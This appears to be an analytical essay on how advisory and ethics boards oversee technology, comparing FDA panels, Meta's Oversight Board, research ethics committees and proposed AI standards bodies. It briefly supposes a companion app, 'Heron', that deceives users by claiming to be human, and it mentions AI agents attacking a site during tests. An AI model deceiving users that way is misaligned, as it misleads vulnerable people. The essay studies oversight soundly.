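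*FDA Leaders Moving to Abandon Advisory Committee Reviews of Specific New Drugs* (Allen, 2025) reports that George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, wanted to stop holding votes on individual drugs because he thought they were redundant now that the agency publishes its rejection letters. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, replied that the agency's staff benefit from hearing other experts before they decide. Califf's argument is better, because a rejection letter comes after the decision and so cannot improve it. Marty Makary, the commissioner in 2025, had held a similar view before he took the job. In 2022 he called the agency's decision to bypass its vaccine committee "a slap in the face to science".

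The agency also disagreed with its advisers more often. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the FDA went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16 per cent of votes from 2020 to 2024. With only seven votes, an unchanged rate of 16 per cent would still produce three or more disagreements about 9 per cent of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is much stronger evidence of a change.

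FDA committees resumed voting on individual products in 2026. In July, one committee voted 9 to 3 against a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and 10 to 3 for a melanoma drug that the FDA had twice rejected (Al-Faruque, 2026). On 30 September, the FDA (2026) announced a national search for new members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its process. But the agency's leadership has kept changing. Makary resigned in May, and Bascom and Cooper (2026) report that his temporary successor is now leaving too.

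More meetings will not help much if the agency picks members for their opinions. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, a job that career staff used to do. Another panel, which met in July to consider peptides, included people who promote them (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). Peptides are unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel narrowly backed wider use of four of them despite a lack of substantive evidence for their benefits and safety (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

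For decades the FDA usually followed its advisers, but it never had to follow their advice and seldom had to ask for it. New leaders could end the practice within a year. An AI company that has always listened to its advisory board could also stop doing so after a change of chief executive.

### The Oversight Board's record

Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on individual posts and more than 300 recommendations about Meta's wider policies, according to Yoshino and Lemos. The board reports that Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations wholly or in part.

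That last figure needs some care. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, reports that Meta "implemented" 75 per cent of its recommendations, with no mention of partial adoption. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 74 per cent for "implementation or progress", which is a looser standard. The board asks Meta for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented, which makes its tally more credible than a company's promise, but it is still assessing the effect of its own work.

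In a quarterly update, Meta (2022) also reported 75 per cent, but that figure included recommendations whose feasibility it was still exploring. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025, but doesn't give the share it adopted. Percentages of this kind don't show how much the recommendations mattered, since a company can accept ten small changes and refuse one that would cost it money.

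Some of the changes were substantial. Meta used to give posts by prominent users extra checks before removing them, and a backlog of these checks could leave harmful posts online for weeks or months. The board made 32 recommendations about this system. Meta later reported that resolution times had fallen by 96 per cent for 90 per cent of the cases in the queue. In another case, the board persuaded Meta to allow a slogan against Iran's supreme leader during mass protests. Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent on the accounts the researchers tracked.

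The board decides very few cases relative to the size of the platforms. Tech Newsday's *Meta paid more attention to the oversight board in the third quarter* (2022) reports that users sent it more than 250,000 appeals in a single quarter. All the decisions in the board's history would cover about one in a thousand of those appeals. The board responds that, like a supreme court, it picks cases whose lessons apply widely. However, Meta can decline to follow those lessons because they are only advice.

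Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since its Oversight Board began. He said effective oversight "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster", with power to change how the platforms work (Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*). In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the changes as hasty, but only in April, when they were already in force. It made 17 recommendations about them (BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*).

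One of the board's founding members accepts in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that responding only to individual cases after harm has occurred is too slow for AI. That seems right, because a company can restore a wrongly deleted post but cannot easily recall an AI model once people have downloaded it.

Meta also controls the board's future income. In 2022 it committed $150 million over three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that the company has since cut funding significantly, told members it may stop after 2028, and has been sending the board fewer cases. In May 2026 the board welcomed new "top-up" money, which MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts at $13 million. The irrevocable trust protects the money already paid in, but Meta can still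 shrink the board by giving it less in the future.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes police body cameras, set up its ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras because the technology was not reliable enough and worked worse for some groups than for others. Axon agreed. This was a success for the board, though in some ways an easy one, because the product did not yet exist and several American cities were turning against face recognition.

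The 2022 disagreement was much sharper. Axon had asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and a majority voted against it. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced without consulting the board that the company would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

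The resignations got attention that the vote had not, but they also ended the board, so nobody was left to object to Axon's next proposal. Schuett and colleagues note that Axon replaced the board later that year with a council that advises on a limited number of products.

In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 names. Axon called the test early field research and argued, correctly, that the technology had improved since 2019. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had sat on the old board, objected that the company had gone ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting. The board's 2019 advice had lasted six years, but it gave former members no right to judge whether its reasons still applied.

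### Microsoft's early test of GPT-4

A board can also lose its chance to object if nobody tells it there is something to review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major uses of OpenAI's models before release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 with an early form of the then-unreleased GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, but later confirmed it.

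The test was apparently small, and there is no evidence that it caused serious harm. But the case suggests that a rule requiring approval is not enough. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it found out. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that one of OpenAI's directors learned of the breach from an employee, just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

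A technical control would have been harder to overlook than a rule. If the company that made the model had withheld the access keys until the safety board recorded its approval, Microsoft's engineers could not have started the test by mistake or out of impatience. This control would still fail if both companies wanted to skip the review.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and investors had no vote.

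Within days, almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered the employees jobs. Many employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

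OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Stokel-Walker notes that the firm attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, although people often describe the episode as a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI. WilmerHale also found that the directors who dismissed Altman had acted within their authority, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check the evidence.

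Trust and safety may be harder to separate than the summary suggests. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If a director can't believe what she hears about safety reviews, her lack of trust is partly a safety problem. Still, nobody has shown that the directors were trying to halt a particular model, so we can't infer much from the case about how OpenAI would have responded to an order to delay one.

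OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove a popular chief executive, but they gave the public almost no reasons, so employees and investors had little to weigh against the obvious damage. The directors also had not secured the support of the staff, without whom the company was worth very little. A specific, well-documented objection to one release would be far easier for everyone to accept. OpenAI's present safety committee has formally requested two delays, apparently without conflict.

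### What gives an objection force

A board that can only advise has to persuade the company to stop. A legal veto is useful mainly because it makes the company either persuade the board or openly break an agreement, and most managers will hesitate to put a decision to break it in writing. The veto needs to cover a specific act, such as moving a model to public servers, or the company may argue that it was only running a test.

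Publishing an objection works when people outside the company can act on it. Medicare could refuse to pay for Aduhelm, and customers can refuse to buy a companion app that deceives them. Publication is weaker when the product is free or users have no alternative, which may be why years of published criticism have not changed Meta's broader direction. It also depends on the board giving reasons that people can follow. A customer can do more with "the app claimed to be human in 22 of 500 long conversations" than with "the board objected to release."

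Resignation hurts the company most when it is sudden, collective and rare. Members can resign only once, and they lose access to the evidence when they leave. A threat to resign may achieve more than resigning, provided the company believes it. Employees can make a similar threat, and at OpenAI theirs was far stronger than the board's. If Heron's engineers had promised not to work on a version the board had rejected, the company would have had to fear their refusal as well as a breach of contract.

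Control of money has so far mostly worked against reviewers, as at Meta, though in principle it could help them. An investor could agree to release part of its funding only after a board approves the system, or an insurer could refuse to cover a product that lacks approval. Either arrangement would give the board's decision immediate financial consequences without a court having to enforce it. But an investor who wants the product launched could waive the condition, so the board would need a say in any waiver.

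### Should a board have a binding veto?

Schuett and colleagues think that binding decisions would probably make a board more effective, but they expect many companies to oppose giving a board that power. The companies have some good arguments against this.

One problem is delay. A model that a board holds back for three months might have helped doctors or found security flaws during that time, and the people who lose out will never know it. The problem is worse because, as calculated earlier, a board of fairly competent members could be wrong in most of its objections if most systems are fit. The best reply is to make wrong objections easy to correct. The board could be required to give its reasons within days, name the evidence that would change its mind, and decide on a retest by a fixed date. It could also block only the part of a product that worries it. Heron's board might let the app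 go on sale with a limit of ten exchanges per conversation while the developer fixed the problems in longer conversations.

Another objection is that nobody elected the reviewers. A handful of professors could keep a useful product from millions of people and face no consequences if they were wrong. Their verdict might also depend on who was on the panel, since research ethics committees sometimes disagree about the same study. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as well to the executives who would otherwise decide, and who are paid more if the product launches. Published reasons, fixed terms and a right of appeal to a second panel would address much of it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee the ethics boards of several companies.

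Companies also argue, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that if they hold back, a less careful rival will go ahead. This argument is weak when a product harms its own users. If Heron is kept off the market because it deceives lonely people, a rival's deceptive app may pick up some of its customers, but that doesn't justify releasing Heron. The argument is stronger for a model whose main danger is speeding up a race between companies, although a veto, like a voluntary pause, can still prevent an accident at the company itself.

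A middle course is to give the board a veto that the company can override only under set conditions. Schuett and colleagues give the example of letting the company's directors overrule the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority. If Heron's board objected by four votes to one, the directors would need four fifths of their votes to release the app. The contract could also add a 30-day waiting period and require the directors to publish the board's objection together with their reply and each director's vote. A company with a good case could still release the app, but directors who merely wanted to meet a launch date would have to explain their decision in public first. They would also know that the record might be used in court if the app later hurt someone.

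## How well research ethics committees have worked

Research on people has had compulsory ethics review for half a century. In the United States, most such studies need approval from a committee called an institutional review board before they start. The country had about 2,300 of these boards in 2021. They have a binding veto, which most AI review boards lack, but nobody has found a reliable way to measure how well they protect people.

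### How an institutional review board works

From 1932 the US Public Health Service studied the course of syphilis in hundreds of Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men until after a press report in 1972. The scandal led Congress in 1974 to require institutions seeking federal money for medical or behavioural research on people to set up review boards. The fullest recent account of the system is *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

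A study needs a board's approval if a federal department that follows the shared rules funds it, or if it tests an FDA-regulated product. Some low-risk work, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt. Privately funded research that doesn't test an FDA-regulated product can fall outside federal review requirements. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to study their moods. Cornell University, where some of the researchers worked, decided that its board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

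A board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members cannot review a study in which they have a conflict of interest. The board reads the protocol (the study plan) and the consent form. It checks that the researchers have kept risks low, will choose participants fairly and will tell them enough to decide whether to take part. It can then approve the study, demand changes or refuse. A university's leaders may block a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has refused.

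A majority of the board's members must meet to review riskier studies, and the board must review the work again at least once a year. A single experienced member can approve many minimal-risk studies. Researchers must report unexpected problems, and the board can suspend its approval.

Much of the rules' force comes from federal funding. An institution that wants this money must promise to follow the rules, and the government can suspend its permission to do research if it breaks that promise. In July 2001 the government halted nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study that one of the university's boards had approved. Most of the work resumed within days or weeks, after the university agreed to make corrections. AI companies face no comparable penalty for ignoring their own ethics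 boards.

### What inspectors find

Two agencies inspect the boards. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA carried out about 133 inspections a year, covering roughly 13 per cent of the organisations it oversees. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research funded by the federal health department, carried out about seven a year. At that rate it would need more than 200 years to visit each of its 1,641 organisations once. Its inspections are more thorough, however. A team of eight to ten people reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and watches the board meet, whereas FDA inspectors read up to three protocols.

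The FDA found serious violations in only 4 per cent of its inspections, while the smaller office found that the board had broken the rules in 42 per cent of its own. Many of the smaller office's visits followed complaints, but that does not explain the gap, because the figure for its routine visits was even higher, at 52 per cent. It is more likely that the office looked harder and that its figure includes lesser violations.

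Neither figure shows how many participants were harmed. The FDA's warning letters most often cited poor minutes and missing written procedures. Good records make a board easier to check, but a board that keeps them can still approve a dangerous study.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed 11 organisations that run research ethics boards, and nine collected data on the boards' performance. Most of the data covered compliance with the rules or matters such as the number of reviews, how long they took and whether researchers were satisfied, rather than how well the boards protected participants. Three organisations tracked unexpected risks, researchers' violations or participants' complaints. Only one surveyed participants about their experience.

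Better measures are hard to design. A study may be safe because the researcher was careful, and someone may be hurt even though the board made a sensible decision given what it knew. A board's best work may also go unrecorded, because the harm it prevented never happened.

Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American hospitals and research centres randomly assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within accepted guidelines. Babies given less oxygen had less eye disease, but more of them died. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the consent forms approved by the lead site's board did not describe all the foreseeable risks. But the trial led paediatricians to recommend higher oxygen levels, which should save lives. The office suspended enforcement while it worked out guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, and had not finished by January 2023.

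Federal advisers have been asking for measures of research ethics committees' effectiveness since 1998. GAO made the same recommendation in 2023 and suggested peer audits, surveys of participants and mock protocols with known ethical faults. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented after the agencies held public meetings and consulted experts, although the health department adopted no new measure.

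### A study that did not exist

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tested three commercial boards by sending them a mock protocol. The investigators had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device for healing women after surgery.

Two of the boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would mark his incisions. A member of the second board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

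The third board thought the device was "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously after asking for a simpler consent form. It had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device. A search of the agency's public database would have exposed the error. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast later closed.

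The investigators also created a fake board, with only a mailbox for an address, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Because the trial was private and tested no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved the new site without registering with anyone. Registration rules have since become stricter.

Only three boards were tested and one failed, which gives almost no indication of how common such failures are. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent, and the investigators had chosen boards that required little paperwork. But the test does show that a company with a bad study could have been rejected by two boards and gone ahead with the third's approval. A developer allowed to choose among several AI reviewers would have the same opportunity unless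 it had to disclose every refusal.

### When two committees judge the same study

Committees also review research on animals. Congress made them compulsory in 1985 after exposés of abuse at several laboratories, according to Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*. (Goodman worked for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals.)

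Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested whether these committees agree with one another. They recruited 50 randomly selected committees, and each submitted three animal behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed. A second committee then reviewed each of the 150 protocols from scratch. A committee could approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer a decision until it had more information, or reject it (*Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, 2001).

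The first and second verdicts agreed no more often than chance would predict, even for the most severe procedures. Reviewers judged 61 per cent of the protocols hard to understand, badly designed or unconvincing about the animals they needed.

The second committees tended to be harsher, perhaps because no colleague's experiment depended on their decision. Harshness alone can produce a lot of disagreement. If the first committees approved 90 per cent of protocols at random and the second approved 40 per cent at random, they would agree only 42 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). If both approved 90 per cent at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time, though their decisions would be just as arbitrary. Plous and Herzog found that the harsher second reviews did not fully explain their result.

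The one thing committees did agree on was how much pain the animals would feel, for which reviewers had detailed categories, according to Varga (2013) in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*. In an earlier study, Rebecca Dresser sent four invented protocols to 32 committees. They mostly agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress, but much less on how to judge whether the research justified using animals at all.

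This is fairly good evidence for giving reviewers a detailed benchmark. Two boards could probably agree on how often Heron, the imaginary companion app, claims to be human, but they would be less likely to agree on whether lonely people should have such an app. Even committees that agree could be wrong, since they could all be applying the same bad standard.

Animal ethics committees also show the risk of relying on reviewers' opinions of their own work. In one American survey that Varga cites, 98 per cent of respondents believed that their committee advanced animal welfare. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 later studies and found that members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to animals, but transcripts and application forms contained only sporadic discussion of alternatives. Committees talked about harms more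 than benefits and often gave vague reasons for their decisions.

There is some evidence that these reviews change experiments. Between 1989 and 2000, committees in Sweden approved a large majority of applications, but approved 18 per cent only after changes, mostly to make the procedures less harmful. These figures are better evidence than a count of meetings, but they don't show how much less the animals suffered. Varga concludes that almost nothing is known about how well the committees protect them.

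### A committee that relaxed its own rules

The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee oversaw a new technology, so its history is closer to what an AI board might face. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg called for a pause in certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, set up the committee that year. NIH's first guidelines, in 1976, banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required laboratories to contain the others at one of four levels of security.

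Scientists then tested whether the fears were justified. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into a laboratory strain of bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. As such results came in, NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, beginning in the late 1970s. By the early 1980s, it had exempted most experiments or left them to local committees.

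The committee met in public and had members from outside science, so critics could hear the case for each change and challenge it. Many of the scientists who advised on the rules wanted to do the research, which was a conflict of interest. But the danger they had feared did not arise, and keeping the strict rules in place would have held back useful medicine for no benefit.

An AI board could copy this sequence by starting with strict limits, funding experiments on the specific danger, and publicly loosening the limits if the results are reassuring. However, the evidence would become outdated much sooner. A strain of bacteria that was harmless in 1979 is probably still harmless, but the safety of one AI model is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

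In the 1980s the committee turned to gene therapy, which treats patients by altering their genes, and in 1990 it approved the first trial to go ahead under its rules. The FDA also had to approve such trials, so in 1997 NIH took away the committee's power to approve them and left it to discuss the most novel ones in public.

Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When NIH asked about other trials that used the same kind of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had promptly reported only 39. Not all of these were due to the treatment, but without the missing reports the committee had little chance of spotting a pattern.

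In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials and gave it a new name and a wider brief on emerging technologies. The FDA, institutional review boards and local biosafety committees already covered the trials, and gene therapy was no longer so unusual. The decision was reasonable, but those other bodies do most of their work in private, so the public lost a place to hear experts argue about a trial before it began. The guidelines also bound only institutions that took NIH money, and companies that took none followed them voluntarily, a limit that matters for AI.

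### Reviews of computing and policing projects

Under federal rules, institutional review boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could therefore approve a harmless experiment in face recognition without asking who might later use the software to track protesters. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to deal with such questions.

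*Ethics and society review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes the first year of a university review process that they helped to create. Researchers who applied for certain AI grants had to submit statements explaining the risks their projects posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields commented on the statements and could ask for revisions. The university's AI institute withheld the money until the researchers had completed the process.

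The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. The issues it raised most often were harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and whether the data represented everyone. In a survey, all respondents were willing to go through the process again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the confidence interval for the 58 per cent figure is wide, from 37 to 77 per cent.

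Changes to research plans are better evidence that the review worked than researchers' satisfaction with it. But the survey recorded what researchers told the people running the review, and the example of animal committees shows that such answers can differ widely from the records. The survey, done in the first year, also could not establish whether researchers kept their promises or whether the finished work did less harm. A follow-up could compare the risk statements with what the projects released.

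In England, West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. It advises on projects such as software that predicts crime, but the chief constable makes the final decision. The committee publishes its minutes and papers, and in 2020 the public learned from the papers that a coding error had greatly exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for predicting who would commit gun and knife violence. The committee had not found the error itself.

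Marion Oswald, Claire Paterson-Young and colleagues published a preliminary study of the committee in 2024. They valued its independent questioning but wanted the police to do more to report what happened to its advice. Oswald had chaired the committee, so she knew it well but was not a detached judge. The recommendation is still sound, because a committee cannot tell whether its advice was good if it never learns what the police did. The public also cannot tell whether the advice made policing fairer without evidence of how the police treated people before and after it.

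### Delay, box-ticking and narrow remits

Researchers complain most about delay. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011) cites a study of cancer care that boards at Harvard, the RAND research institute and the National Cancer Institute had already approved. When the researchers sent it to 65 institutions, 20 of the local boards demanded changes to the protocol, which caused delays of more than a year, and 35 demanded changes to the consent form. In a trial on Parkinson's disease, 76 per cent of the changes to the consent form only inserted an institution's standard wording. Local boards changed nothing substantial in that trial's protocol, and the process cost more than $100,000.

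Rice is a doctor arguing a case and chose his examples to support it, but the waste was real. It came largely from making many boards review the same study, so since 2020 federal rules have required most federally funded studies that span several American institutions to use a single board.

Having a single board review a study for all its sites is quicker, but the board's mistakes then affect every site. Businesses now do much of the reviewing. Independent boards, most of them commercial, reviewed 25 per cent of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021. Private equity firms have invested in these boards, and mergers have reduced their number. By the FDA's count, they handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it chose to inspect. The agency now plans to inspect each of them at least once every five years.

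The complaint that boards just tick boxes is also fair. Kutz cites a 1996 GAO report that some boards spent only one or two minutes on a review. Checklists help catch missing forms, but the boards that stopped the fictitious device did so because somebody read the protocol and asked an awkward question. An AI board could test its reviewers in the same way, for instance by having an outside evaluator give them a file on an imaginary model, with a serious fault buried in the transcripts, to see who finds it. This would cost little and would be a better measure of protection than the number of files reviewed.

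The third complaint, about narrow remits, is harder to answer. A board that considers only participants will miss harms to everyone else. But reviewers agree most when the question is narrow and the criteria are detailed, so a wider remit would probably make their verdicts less predictable. Stanford uses a separate panel for the wider questions. The panel asks researchers to identify social risks and plan for them, while the institutional review board continues to apply the rules on participants. An AI board could likewise set firm pass marks for measurable faults and require a published response on broader harms.

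### Where AI is different

A university's board reviews the work of many researchers, and refusing one study does the university little harm. An AI board often reviews a single company, and its refusal may hold back the product that pays for both the company and the board. Its members may also find it harder to say no to the same few managers they deal with every month. A university has a strong reason to keep its board even after an unwelcome decision, because it would lose its federal research money without one. An AI company that funds its own research has no such reason unless a law or contract gives it one.

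Researchers also need the board's permission before they change an approved protocol, except to remove an immediate danger, and a separate data monitoring committee often watches the results. An AI system may get new tools, instructions or training every few weeks, far too often for a yearly review. Rules for AI review would have to define which changes need new approval, such as access to users' bank accounts or a longer memory of their conversations.

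The largest difference is that an AI system can harm people who never consented to the risk. People who join a trial can read about its risks, decline or leave. But Hugging Face never agreed to the tests during which OpenAI's agents attacked it. If Heron persuaded a user to cut off his family, his children would be affected even though they had never opened the app. Consent forms can't address harms like these, so the board would have to consider people who are neither customers nor participants, and find a way to hear from them.

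An AI board has an easier job than a medical board in one respect. Heron's board can have an evaluator hold thousands of private conversations with the app and see how it behaves before the first customer signs up, while a medical board has to decide from a written plan before anyone takes the drug.

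## Review bodies shared by several companies or required by law

A review board that serves one company depends on that company's continued support. Google closed its council within days, and Meta has been shrinking the Oversight Board's budget. A company would find it harder to withdraw from a body that also reviewed its competitors, and harder still if the law required the review.

A company has less reason to skip a test that its competitors must also take. The developer of Heron, the imaginary companion app, had to wait for a retest while rival apps stayed on sale. If those apps had needed to pass the same honesty test, the developer could not have complained of losing customers to less scrupulous companies.

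A shared body can also keep operating if one member leaves after a dispute. If six companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a sixth of its income, whereas Heron's board would lose all its income if its only funder left. The shared body's reviewers would also gain experience faster. If they had already found the same fault in three other apps, they would have asked for long conversations with Heron on the first day.

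Large companies could write the shared rules around methods they already use and leave smaller rivals to catch up. Even if nobody intended it, the costs would weigh more on small companies. A $2 million review takes 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, and 20 per cent of the revenue of one with $10 million. Standards may also be weak if every member has to agree to them, because the least willing member then in effect decides them. Critics of one company's weak standard can point to a better one elsewhere, but not if the whole industry has adopted the same standard.

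### From Hassabis's proposal to a private authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most capable AI models. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

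The body would use a set of benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and could also cover deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies would help write the early tests. The body would later develop its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. In a serious enough situation, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

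Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the watchdog to start work before the end of the year. Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. The administration drafted an executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

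In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Chinese journalist 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

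Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 6 December, it had apparently not launched.

Under the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into detailed standards, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that it would concentrate on testing and audits instead of general ethical guidelines. That focus is sensible, but an authority that tested only for severe dangers could not tell Heron's users whether the app lies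 to them.

According to 李, the working group for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the government's testing centre, and it had not set the membership rules. The group did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, although their models could come under the standards later if the models became capable enough. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers, which matter more than these other questions.

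The names under discussion show that most qualified people have ties to the industry. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. METR might want the authority's approval as an auditor, and Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI, which the foundation controls. Both know the subject unusually well. The working group may not have approached either of them.

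Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He has a commercial interest, but he is right that it matters who writes the rules. Hassabis proposed exempting models below the frontier, which would protect most small companies but not a challenger that had just reached the frontier, if its three largest competitors had written the test.

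A private authority that coordinated a slowdown could also face lawsuits under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. American courts have given financial self-regulators some protection from such lawsuits because a public agency supervises them. The planned authority would have no supervisor, so coordinating a slowdown would be the riskiest of its powers to use, though it might also be the most important one in an emergency.

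### FINRA and its public supervisor

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses their staff and helps resolve disputes with customers. Member fees pay for it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, but it gets much of its power from the law, which generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join. FINRA can make them hand over documents and testify, and it can fine them, suspend or bar individual brokers, and expel a firm.

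The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its governors. In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review. If Congress gave an AI authority similar powers, that authority would probably need similar supervision.

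FINRA bars or suspends hundreds of people in a typical year, far more than any AI review body, but its effect on the rest of the industry is less impressive. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The economists could study this because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories.

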